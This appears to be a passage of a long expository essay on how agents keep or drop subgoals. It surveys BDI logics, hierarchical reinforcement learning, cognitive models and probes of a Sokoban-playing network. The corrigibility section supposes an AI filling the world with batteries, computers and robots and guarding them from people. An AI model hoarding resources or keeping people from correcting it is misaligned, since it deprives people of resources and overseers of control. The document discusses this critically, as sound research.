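A single-minded agent fetches the key even if the door is already open, because it can still get the key and its rule doesn't check whether the subgoal is useful. An open-minded agent can do better because it drops an intention that is no longer among its goals, but the rule doesn't specify what would remove the key from those goals when the door opens. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, which excludes a key the agent believes it can't get but not one it no longer needs.

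Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent eventually gives up every intention, so that it can't put things off forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. It follows that a blindly committed agent that intends to get the key will inevitably come to believe it has the key, though that belief may be false.

Rao and Georgeff also single out as particularly interesting a mixed strategy in which the agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Once it has committed to a means, it doesn't reconsider it. Taken literally, these rules for dropping intentions would let the means outlast the end, so the agent could stop wanting the prize and still go for the key.

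### Linking a subgoal to its parent

Khan and Lespérance, in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, avoid this by always storing a subgoal together with the goal it serves. In their example, an agent that wants to be rich adopts working hard as a means, so it adds "be rich and work hard" to its list at a lower priority than "be rich". If it then decides to be energetic in order to work hard, it adds "be rich, work hard and be energetic". When the agent drops a goal, it removes every entry containing it. Dropping "work hard" therefore removes the second and third entries and leaves "be rich", while dropping "be rich" removes all three.

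A general proof shows that dropping a parent goal removes its subgoals from the list, while dropping a subgoal leaves its parent in place. The agent may still aim at a removed subgoal if its other goals together require it, which is reasonable because a means can have more than one use.

In the locked room, the entries would be "take the prize", "take the prize and open the door", and "take the prize, open the door and get the key". If the prize spoils and the agent drops the goal of taking it, it deletes all three entries. If the prize becomes impossible to reach, all three goals become impossible, so the agent stops pursuing them but keeps them on its list in case things change.

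The case of the open door is harder to handle. Khan and Lespérance say that an agent should also drop a subgoal when it achieves the parent, but their proof covers only the case where the agent drops the parent. Once the door is open, the agent can still satisfy the third entry, and it still has to get the key to do so. So besides combining the goals in one entry, the agent must drop "open the door" when it sees that the door is open. This removes the second and third entries and leaves the agent free to take the prize.

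Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* builds this step into CANPLAN2, a programming language for agents. Each goal has a condition for success, a condition for failure and a program for achieving it, and any subgoals sit inside that program. If an agent with the goal of opening a door comes to believe that the door is open, the language discards the whole program for opening it, including the subgoal of getting the key. The agent updates its goals this way at the end of every cycle of acting and observing.

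Sardina and Padgham illustrate a related problem with a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, an earlier language, might give up on quenching its thirst altogether, while one written in CAN, a predecessor of CANPLAN2, might wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. A CANPLAN2 agent can abandon a blocked subgoal when there is another way to achieve the parent goal, so it gives up on soda and buys water.

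But a CANPLAN2 agent looks for another way only when it is stuck. Suppose the door stays locked, but someone opens a window beside the prize. The agent can still get the key, use it to open the door, and reach the prize. Its records are still correct, so it keeps trying to get a key it no longer needs. To notice that the window is a better route, it would have to compare its plans again, which stable intentions are meant to avoid.

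### How often to reconsider

Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, describe the same problem in an air-traffic system under test at Sydney airport. The system works out a landing order, but the wind may change during the calculation or while the aircraft are flying to meet their assigned landing times. Under decision theory, the system would choose again whenever something changed, which could use up the time available for acting. An ordinary computer program would run to the end without checking for changes, so it could keep following a plan that no longer works.

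*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared these approaches in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The experiments varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and measured the share of available points each agent scored. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a plan had failed or that a better opportunity had appeared.

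The speed of change affects whether a bold or a cautious agent does better. Suppose the key is ten steps away and P is the chance that the door opens during the walk, with the opening equally likely just before each step. A bold agent never checks the door, so it wastes 5.5 steps on average if the door opens, for an expected loss of 5.5P steps. A cautious agent checks before every step and wastes none, but suppose each check takes as long as half a step. Its checks then take as long as 5 steps if the door stays locked and 2.75 on average if it opens, for an expected loss of 5 − 2.25P steps. The cautious agent does better only if P is above about 65%, or about 17% if a check takes a tenth of a step.

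If each check still carries the original loss of half a step, an agent that checks just once, after five steps, has an expected loss of 0.5 + 2.5P steps. This is better than never checking if P is above about 17%, and better than checking before every step if P is below about 95%. An agent can therefore have good reason to keep a subgoal for a few steps after it has become useless. A tester who saw only those steps might wrongly conclude that the agent had come to value the key for its own sake, so the test has to run long enough to include the agent's next check.

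### Goals that fade from memory

Human memory doesn't store goals as reliably as a program does. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton (2002), in *Memory for Goals*, argued that people have no special stack for their goals and keep them in ordinary memory, where they fade and compete with one another. In a simplified version of their model, a goal's activation, which determines how easily it comes to mind, is:

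activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. Suppose someone thinks of a goal ten times in the first four seconds. Its activation is then ln(10/2), or about 1.6. If they don't think of it again, its activation falls to ln(10/10), or 0, 100 seconds after they formed it. At that point, a subgoal that they formed four seconds earlier and have also thought of ten times has an activation of about 1.6, so it comes to mind much more easily than its parent goal.

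A person therefore needs a cue to return to a suspended goal, such as a visible object they associate with it. Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and must often set one goal aside to work on another. The model also helps explain why people leave the original in a photocopier. Once they have their copies, which were the main goal, little reminds them to take the original.

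A person can forget a parent goal while its subgoal is still active, as when someone walks into the kitchen and can't remember why. This cannot happen in Soar's stack, where a subgoal disappears along with its parent. The person has only forgotten the parent goal, though, and the right cue can bring it back.

### A goal system meant to rule out displacement

*Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky introduced the terms "parent goal" and "child goal", also proposed a design in which a means could not become an end. The AI would have a single ultimate goal, Friendliness, which roughly meant benefiting people and not harming them. Everything else would be a subgoal. The AI would want to improve itself, for example, only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later. Friendliness would not have to outweigh these subgoals, because all their desirability would derive from it.

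Yudkowsky calls the ideal version of this design a "cleanly causal goal system". In it, the AI has only decisions, ultimate goals and beliefs about what leads to what. He calls a subgoal that overrides the ultimate goal a "syntax error", because a subgoal is only a prediction and has no desirability of its own to weigh against that goal.

An AI of this kind also has to check the whole route from means to end. Suppose keys usually open doors and open doors usually lead to prizes, but the red key opens only an empty cupboard. The AI should give the red key no value, even though both generalizations are true. Yudkowsky contrasts his design with one in which desirability spreads by association. If such an AI had the goal of producing a loud noise and had observed lightning along with thunder, it might start flashing its monitor because it had come to value bright light. It might likewise come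 to value keys because it usually finds them near prizes.

Yudkowsky suggested that the AI catch out-of-date subgoals by rechecking all of a subgoal's parents before any major action, which he thought would take little computing power on fast hardware. He also wanted the AI to record which subgoal each of its mental shortcuts served, so that it could cancel the shortcut once that subgoal was no longer valid. This would solve the problem with Soar's learned rule, which can remain after the subgoal that produced it is gone.

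People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if the AI found curiosity more interesting than Friendliness. He replied that, in his design, whether a line of thought counts as an ultimate goal does not depend on how interesting or successful it is. The AI might give more computing time to methods that had worked well, but this would not turn curiosity into an end. This answer depends on keeping a line of thought's success separate from its status as a goal. Yudkowsky contrasts his design with neural networks, where he suggests that positive feedback could wipe out whole systems of thought. Current language models are neural networks, so his argument gives their developers little assurance.

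His own design may also have a weak point, which he discusses in a footnote. He imagines an AI that achieves a goal that no later event can undo. Every action then has zero desirability, and the AI might stop, act at random, or pursue a subgoal that it still had marked as valid. He suggests that the last could happen if the processes that remove outdated subgoals stopped first, since those processes are themselves only a means to the AI's goal and lose their purpose once the AI has achieved it.

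### What someone can check

Stored records make it easier to investigate whether a subgoal has displaced the goal it serves. A tester can look up "get the key", follow its link to "open the door" and then to "take the prize", and compare today's records with last month's. The records also separate what the agent is aiming for from what it expects to happen, which a cached value for the whole situation doesn't do. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, for example, someone can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain.

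But storing a subgoal separately also makes it possible for the subgoal to remain after the reason for it is gone. The result depends on how the program treats an entry with no parent. If it deletes such entries, losing the link ends the subgoal. If it keeps them without treating them as ends, the agent has no record of why it wanted the key, and restoring the link would solve the problem. But if the program treats every entry without a parent as an end, losing one link is enough to cause displacement.

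The tester also has to show that the list guides the agent's behaviour. Soar, for example, can fetch a key because of a learned rule, even when its stack contains no subgoal to get one.

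## Subgoals handed to a separate controller

An agent can also split the work of pursuing a subgoal between two controllers, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. A manager picks a target, such as the key, and a worker learns how to reach it. In many versions, the worker receives a reward for reaching the target but none for obtaining the prize. Fetching the key is therefore the worker's final goal, even though it is only a means to the prize for the agent as a whole.

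### Options, and when to break them off

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an "option" as a course of action with three parts: the situations in which the agent may start it, a policy for acting while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. One of the paper's examples is opening a door. The agent may start this option only where there is a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step.

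An option needs only a policy and a stopping rule, not a goal. Sutton and colleagues train an option towards a subgoal by giving a value to each situation in which it may stop. In a simulated grid of four rooms, they gave one hallway out of a room a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, and the agent learned how to reach the first. They chose the subgoals themselves and left open where an agent would get its own.

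An agent may have good reason to stop an option early. Suppose it is four steps from the key, and the key is six steps from the prize. Someone then opens the door, so the agent can walk straight to the prize in five steps. If each step costs one point, carrying on costs 10 points and choosing again costs 5. Sutton and colleagues' rule is to interrupt an option whenever:

V(s) > Q(s, o)

Here V(s) is the value of choosing afresh in situation s, and Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o until it stops by itself. Following this rule provably never lowers the agent's expected return, and raises it if the agent has any chance of reaching a point where switching is better.

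In one simulation, an agent crossed an open space using seven options, each of which led to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before choosing again. When it could interrupt an option partway and choose another, it cut corners and took 474 steps. The shortest possible route took 425.

The cautious agents in Tileworld lost time whenever they reconsidered. Deciding whether to interrupt is much faster, because the agent has already worked out both values and only has to compare them. But the proof assumes that the values are correct. If the prize has spoiled and the manager has only cached values, it compares two outdated numbers and may well continue to the key.

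Sutton and colleagues point out that options would help even an agent that chose again at every step, because options can make the values much faster to compute.

### Managers and workers

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton modelled their hierarchy on a feudal estate. They divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and gave every region at every level its own manager. Only the managers at the lowest level move the agent. Each of the others can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region.

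Under the principle of "reward hiding", managers reward the level below for carrying out an order, whether or not doing so serves the managers' own task. A worker ordered to go east earns its reward for going east, even if the order was a mistake, and earns nothing if it goes north, even if it reaches the goal. Under "information hiding", the worker also doesn't know what task its manager received from above.

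In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the system at first learned more slowly than an ordinary learner because many of its early moves did not carry out any order, but later it learned much faster. When the goal was moved, the system kept searching the old place for a while, then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Workers also learn to carry out unnecessary orders, which takes time, and a worker with access to the higher goal could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager.

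The usefulness test gives different results for the worker and the whole agent. If the prize loses its value but the manager keeps ordering the worker to fetch the key, the worker keeps fetching it. If the manager stops giving that order, the agent stops fetching keys, although the worker hasn't changed. The worker's behavior isn't goal displacement, because it never pursued the key as a means to the prize. It isn't specific to keys either, since the worker will go to a ladder if ordered to. Treating an ordered subgoal as an end is probably dangerous only if the worker can act without orders or influence which orders it receives.

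Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level agent from neural networks and tested it on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb down ladders and avoid a skull to get a key worth 100 points, then earns another 300 for opening a door. An ordinary deep reinforcement learner scored 0 because it almost never reached the key by chance.

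The agent chooses and pursues a target as follows:

1. An object detector, which the researchers built by hand, finds possible targets on the screen, such as the key, the doors and the ladders.
2. The manager looks at the last four screens and picks one target.
3. The agent marks the target's position on an extra image and gives this to the worker along with the screens.
4. The worker moves the player, and an internal critic rewards it if the player reaches the target.
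5. Once the player reaches the target, the manager picks another. The manager learns from the points scored in the game.

The researchers first had the manager pick targets at random for about 2.3 million steps while the worker practised. They then trained both together for another 2 million steps. The agent learned to score about 400 points per game by getting the key and opening a door.

This agent represents its subgoal explicitly, as a mark on an image that a tester can see and change. But the key is both a means of opening a door and a source of points, since it scores 100 points even if the player never opens a door. An agent pursuing points therefore has a reason to fetch the key even with the door removed.

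In a simpler experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, an agent starts at the second of six positions in a row, and the game ends when it reaches the first. It then earns 1 if it has visited the sixth position and 0.01 if it hasn't. This is closer to the locked room because the sixth position, like the key, brings no reward of its own. When the agent tries to move right, it moves left instead half the time. An ordinary learner ended up earning 0.01, while the two-level agent averaged about 0.13. An agent that always tried to move right until it reached the sixth position would average about 0.21.

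In Kulkarni and colleagues' design, a subgoal stays in place until the agent reaches it or the game ends. If a door opened while the player was on the way to the key, the player would still go to the key. The researchers list the ability to abandon a subgoal early among the features their agent lacked.

### The room with two doors

A worker that ignores the final goal can also choose a bad route to a sensible subgoal. Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then walk to a prize.

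| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A worker given only the subgoal of leaving the room uses the near door, because it is 3 steps away and the other door is 5. The robot therefore walks 13 steps when it could have walked 9.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses a similar maze to distinguish two standards for a hierarchical policy. A policy is recursively optimal if each part does its own task as well as possible, given how the parts below it behave. It is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. In the table, the 13-step route is recursively optimal and the 9-step route is hierarchically optimal.

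The designer can correct the worker's choice by giving each door a value for the rest of the journey, −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one. The worker then compares totals of −13 and −9 and takes the far door. It still doesn't represent the prize, but the door values give it the information about the prize that it needs.

These values go out of date when the prize moves. If the prize is now one step from the near door and 11 from the far door, a worker with the old values still goes through the far door, and the robot walks 16 steps instead of 4. A worker with no door values would have chosen the near door, but only by luck.

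Dietterich aimed for recursive optimality because it lets an agent learn a task such as "leave the room" once and reuse it for many goals. An agent can learn how much to value each door by guessing, solving the whole problem and correcting the guesses, but this isn't always faster than solving the problem without a hierarchy. The designer can also write several versions of the task with different door values and let the agent learn which works best. In practice, Dietterich relied on the programmer to choose suitable values.

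He also describes a mistake that keeps the robot from ever reaching its goal. Suppose the robot can walk back through the doors, and the programmer defines the second room's task as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room. Its task there is to leave, so it returns to the second room and the cycle repeats. The robot keeps completing subgoals without reaching the goal because the programmer defined one of them badly, not because they have become ends for the agent as a whole.

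### Bare and conditional subgoals

The subgoal "leave the room" doesn't specify what has to remain possible afterwards. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* (Yudkowsky and others, last updated 2017) distinguishes bare subgoals like this one from conditional subgoals, using the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips. A bare subgoal is to get control of matter, whether or not the agent can then turn it into paperclips. A conditional subgoal is to get control of matter in a way that still lets the agent make paperclips. In symbols, if W′ is the bare subgoal and U is the number of paperclips, the conditional subgoal W includes only those ways of achieving W′ for which E[U | W], the expected number of paperclips, is high.

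The entry responds to an objection to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. According to the objection, agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than agents that want them for something else, so the most capable agents in the real world would all value resources as ends.

Arbital replies that any capable agent already has to stop its steps from interfering with one another, even to walk across a room without tangling its limbs. Making those steps also serve a final goal should add little work. The best chess programs, for example, search for the move that gives the best chance of winning, rather than having one part that always protects the queen and another that fights for the centre. Even if conditional subgoals took 5% more computation, an agent that cared about the final goal would do better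 to use them than to build a helper that hoarded resources and never gave them back.

Arbital makes an exception to this argument for small tasks. An agent can plan how to lay the next stretch of railway track without thinking about what the train will carry, as long as none of the methods it is considering could damage its larger goals. Dayan and Hinton's workers all have bare subgoals, but a worker in a maze meets this condition because the worst it can do is waste steps. The condition fails for a worker that could lay track by building a superintelligence devoted to laying track. A bare subgoal is therefore riskier for a worker with more ways to act, such as a language-model agent that receives a task from another agent and has many tools.

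The argument also applies only to an agent that considers the final goal when choosing its helpers. A programmer who is short of computing power or a training process that rewards each part separately may still use bare subgoals.

### An agent with nothing but subgoals

Some alignment researchers have used the difference between ends and conditional subgoals as the basis for a proposal about AI safety. They want an AI that is "corrigible", meaning roughly that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Their argument has four steps:

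1. A real subgoal comes with implicit constraints. An agent that wants the key only for the sake of the prize will avoid breaking the door or the prize on its way to the key. If it wanted the key as an end, it would have no such reason for care.
2. The constraints become broader when the agent doesn't know what it will need later, or works with others towards the same end. It then has reason to leave useful things intact, behave predictably and let the others see what it is doing.
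3. Many different goals produce roughly the same constraints, because they depend on the same things, such as money, tools and space to work.
4. An agent could therefore keep the constraints and have no terminal goal at all. It would stay out of the way of most other agents, including people, whatever their goals were.

The first step is plausible for a capable planner, but it doesn't describe every subgoal that real agents have. Nothing prevents the worker in the room with two doors from making the rest of the journey longer. Good plans also sometimes block other subgoals for a while. For example, a restaurant that closes for a month to build a bigger kitchen stops its cooks from serving anyone, but it may serve more people in the long run.

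An agent may not need constraints to avoid harming its final goal. Before each action, it could check whether the action would harm that goal. One critic thinks this method is more common in simple situations. If so, removing the final goal would also remove the protection, because the agent would have nothing to check its actions against.

Constraints become more attractive when an agent pursues many subgoals at once. If it controls ten robots with four possible moves each, it has 4^10 (about a million) combinations to check at every step. It could avoid most of this work by limiting each robot to moves that are local and easy to undo.

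But it is hard to write a constraint that is neither too strict nor too loose. Applied strictly, a rule against irreversible actions would stop the agent from cooking an egg. If the rule allowed exceptions, a clever agent might find a harmful action that counted as one. The same critic suggests that a corrigible agent should ask the person in charge when it is unsure, but the proposed agent doesn't necessarily have anyone in charge.

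Supporters reply that the constraints needn't be strict rules. The agent could instead give everything an internal price. The price of using up a tool, for example, would equal the harm its loss would do to the other subgoals. This is more flexible, and it resembles the values Dietterich gave to the doors. But the agent has to know what to price, and the loss of people's trust, for example, may be very hard to price because people respond to an agent's actions in complicated ways. Stable prices may also not exist for things whose value to one user depends on how many others have them.

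The second step covers only those who share the agent's goals. Cooks in the same kitchen have reason to tell one another where they left the eggs because they all want the restaurant to succeed, but that gives them no reason to help a taxi driver in another city. The proposal's supporters acknowledge this limit and rely on the third step to extend the protection to people with different goals.

Critics object that an agent that looked after whatever is useful for most goals might fill the world with batteries, computers and robots, and then guard them from people. Supporters answer that the agent's constraints would forbid this if it interfered with most other goals, and that the agent would let others use whatever it built. This answer assumes that the constraints already take other people's goals into account. If an agent learned its constraints by serving one goal, they reflect what that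 goal needs, which may not include leaving resources for other people.

The proposal's weakest point is therefore the move from subgoals with a shared parent to agents with unrelated ends. Removing the terminal goal also leaves the source of the constraints unclear. The far door was worth more than the near one only because of where the prize was. Without a prize, the designer would have to average over many possible prizes, and the result would depend on which ones the designer included. The proposal's supporters call it an informal picture that still needs a precise definition, and they suggest training AI systems to work alongside copies of themselves to see what develops.

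### Whether learned hierarchies keep their subgoals

Dayan and Hinton's workers had separate subgoals because the designers rewarded them for carrying out separate orders. Researchers have also tried to train a hierarchy using only the reward for the whole task, to see whether it develops subgoals of its own.

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a well-known method of this kind, which learns both how each option acts and when it stops. In the grid of four rooms, the options tended to stop near the doorways, which are also the best subgoals by Solway and colleagues' measure. When the researchers moved the goal, the agent recovered faster than agents without options.

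But learned options often collapse. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes two common outcomes, in which either every option shrinks to a single step or one option runs for the entire task. Bacon and colleagues had noticed this themselves and suggested a reason: an agent can solve any task of this kind with single actions, so the reward doesn't favor longer options. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes a third form of collapse, in which several options become nearly the same.

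One remedy for the collapse is a "deliberation cost", which makes the agent switch options only when the gain exceeds a set amount. This resembles Bratman's reason for having stable intentions, but the designer has to choose the amount, and the right amount may differ from task to task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* instead adds a reward for options that behave differently from one another. The 2025 overview still lists a general solution as an open problem.

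Hierarchies can improve performance without giving an agent useful subgoals. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested several possible benefits of hierarchy on simulated tasks that involved walking, navigating and moving objects. Most of the benefit came from better exploration. An agent that pursues one target for many steps reaches places that an agent choosing each step at random would rarely see. Simpler exploration methods without a hierarchy performed about as well.

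Liu and Jing (2026) reach a similar conclusion about option-critic in *When Do Options Help?*, finding that its learned stopping rule adds nothing. If the stopping rule and the controller that picks options use the same values, the rule stops the option at every step. If only the controller explores, the rule can block its exploration. In some cases, the agent's losses then grow in proportion to the time it spends on the task, whereas an agent that always stops each option after one step loses far less. Forcing every option to stop after one step didn't change how performance improved as the number of options grew.

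The extra options instead helped by serving as backups for one another, without making any single option better. In about three fifths of situations in a typical option, the agent settled on the first action that looked good and never tried another. As Liu and Jing added options, the chance that all of them failed in the same situation fell from 59% to 4%, which is about what six options would give if each failed independently 59% of the time. When the researchers restored exploration, one option was enough to solve the task.

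Better performance is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned separate subgoals. To show that it has, a researcher would need to find options that lead to different places, last for more than a step and affect what the agent does. Option-critic's failures don't rule out learned subgoals in other systems. Researchers have since looked for controllers of this kind inside networks that had already learned to predict behaviour.

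## Subgoals as patterns inside trained networks

Most neural networks have no built-in managers or workers. They learn from examples or rewards, and anything they use to keep a long task in order has to develop during training. Twenty years ago, psychologists were already disagreeing about whether networks would develop goals in this way, using the example of making a cup of coffee.

### Coffee without goals

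In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out that a simple chain, in which each action triggers the next, can't explain ordinary behaviour. Someone who has just picked up a spoon may be about to add sugar or to stir, so they need some record of what they are in the middle of doing. Most later models supplied this record with a hierarchy of units. A unit for making coffee activates a unit for adding sugar, which activates units for simple movements. In Cooper and Shallice's 2000 version, goal units controlled the flow of activity between levels, and a unit above the lowest level stayed active until the model had achieved all the relevant subgoals.

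Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), objected that modellers usually built these hierarchies by hand. They asked how a hierarchy would represent the routines of a waiter whose three regular customers take no sugar, one scoop and two scoops. A single unit for adding sugar can't distinguish between the customers, but a separate unit for each wouldn't capture how much the three routines have in common.

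Their alternative was a recurrent network, in which activity at each step depends partly on activity at the step before. They trained it to make coffee and tea without giving it any goal units. A single pattern of activity across the network represented both the current subtask and the larger task. When they degraded this pattern, the network made errors like those of absent-minded people and of patients with apraxia, who have trouble carrying out everyday tasks with objects. If people work the same way, "add sugar" describes their behavior but is not a separate item that causes it.

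Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied that explicit goals do cause behaviour, and that a model needs them to explain people's errors and how flexibly they substitute one means for another. For example, someone who finds the sugar bowl empty can open a packet instead. A network that has learned only which action usually comes next may not represent the fact that the bowl and the packet serve the same purpose. Botvinick and Plaut responded the same year, in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, that their critics had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for fundamental problems with the theory.

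People do seem to have the flexibility that Cooper and Shallice's argument requires. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine procedure to changed circumstances. But this doesn't show that people have separate goal units, because a network without them might become just as flexible with a different kind of training. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also argues that Botvinick and Plaut's network can't account for goal-directed behaviour, and proposes reinforcement learning as the remedy, which gives a network at least some information about what its actions are for.

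### What would count as a subgoal

Whether a trained network contains subgoals is easier to settle with an agreed test. A pattern of activity is a good candidate for the subgoal "get the key" if it meets four conditions:

1. A probe can read from it that the agent is going to get the key.
2. It forms before the agent gets the key.
3. Changing it changes the agent's behaviour to match. For example, replacing it with the pattern for "get the ladder" sends the agent to the ladder.
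4. It disappears or changes when the agent no longer needs the key.

A readable pattern is weak evidence by itself. The probe may get the answer from information about the room, so researchers compare it with a probe that is given only the room. The third condition matters because the network may also contain information it never uses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) combines the first and third conditions in its definition of a "causally represented" plan. The fourth condition applies the usefulness test to the network's activity as well as its behaviour. Without it, the pattern could just as easily represent an end as a means.

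### A network that plans its pushes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 for every step. Walking round to the far side of a box earns nothing, so, like fetching the key, it is useful only because of what it lets the agent do next, which is push the box in the direction it needs to go.

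The networks in these studies use a design called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Their memory is a grid that corresponds to the board, and the main versions update it three times before each move. They learn by trial and error, without being given subgoals or a model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's memory to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. In the second of the network's three layers, the scores for the four directions were 0.91 to 0.93 for pushes and 0.82 to 0.83 for steps.

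A probe that saw only the board did much worse. Even when it could also see the eight neighbouring squares, it scored only 0.40 to 0.42 for the four directions of push, while a probe with the same view of the network's memory scored 0.93 to 0.94. The network had therefore done most of the computation needed to predict the pushes before the probe read its memory.

Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes to watch its plans form. The network updated its memory 15 times during this pause, and the plan in its memory came to match the agent's later actions more closely. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, which resembles bidirectional search. In one level, the initial plan was to push a box through a short corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. A few updates later, the plan used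 a longer route instead.

The researchers then changed the plans directly to test whether they controlled the agent's behaviour. In 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and marked the first square of the long route with a pattern for the correct direction. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of similar strength.

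In another 200 levels, they used the same method to make the agent push a box along a longer route. It worked in 56% of attempts in the first layer, 73% in the second and 81% in the third. Random patterns worked in 32%, 31% and 4%, so the evidence for the first layer is fairly weak. They kept marking the short route as "never" at every step, so these results show that the plan guides behaviour, but not that a changed plan lasts once the marking stops.

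### What the network does not seem to store

Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on difficult levels from a standard collection. They also looked for something closer to the usual meaning of a subgoal, such as the next box the agent would deal with and the next target it would fill.

| What the probe reads | F1 | Change altered behaviour as intended, average | Best case |
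|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next move from a square | 0.86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 0.72 | 7% | 21% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 6% | 15% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 5% | 13% |

The best-case column counts a success if the researchers could produce at least one of the possible alternatives, because the agent often resisted changes that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. Only the box directions strongly affected behaviour. The probe could often identify which box came next, but changing that information rarely changed what the agent did. The network seems to rely on a map of pushes, though a person might describe the agent as having the subgoal "deal with the left-hand box". It may also represent the next box in a form that these probes didn't capture.

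Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found they could read this map without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the board. In a channel for rightward pushes, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right when it is on that square. The researchers identified 59 of these "path channels", including some for the agent's own movements and some that combine several directions.

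The researchers tested the channels' role by erasing what each one had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. The share of levels the network solved fell by 58% when they erased the path channels and by 11% when they erased the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. In a separate test, changing the channels for box movements redirected the agent 86% of the time.

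The trained connections between channels build the plan one square at a time:

1. Connections that respond to boxes and targets start short paths beside them.
2. Other connections extend each path by a square, usually straight ahead. The connections for turning are weaker, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path. These values can also spread back along it and erase a dead end.
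4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they trained separately. They don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, a decision that a list of subgoals would make explicit.

### How long a plan lasts

The network can plan a push long before it happens. In the 2024 study, probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. For comparison, a typical level in the training set takes about 30 steps to solve.

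A plan that lasts this long sometimes needs two different pushes from the same square, such as first to the right and later downward. The network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel, where the immediate push can't suppress it. Once the agent has made the first push, that push no longer suppresses the later one, which moves into a short-term channel. A suspended subgoal in Soar's stack is also held until later, but this network has no separate record of what the later push is waiting for.

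The network erases each step of its plan once the agent has carried it out, because the input showing the agent or a box in its new position cancels the move that brought it there. This is similar to Rao and Georgeff's rule that an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has fulfilled it, but the network also drops plans that can no longer work. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the level had started, the network found another route in all five of their examples.

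The network was less reliable when a change created a better option. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of their five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The CANPLAN2 agent has the same weakness when someone opens a window beside the prize, because its existing plan still works. Five examples are too few to estimate how often the network misses a better route, but they show that it can keep a plan after the original reason for it no longer holds.

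A plan can also fade. On a board of 40 by 40 squares, much larger than those in training, the network's planned paths weakened as they grew and didn't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the connections that maintain the plan by 1.2, which let the network solve some of these larger levels. Larger multipliers could leave it unable to backtrack from a wrong path.

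When the researchers in the 2024 study stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, the network usually replaced it with a better one and followed that instead.

### Planned for a reason

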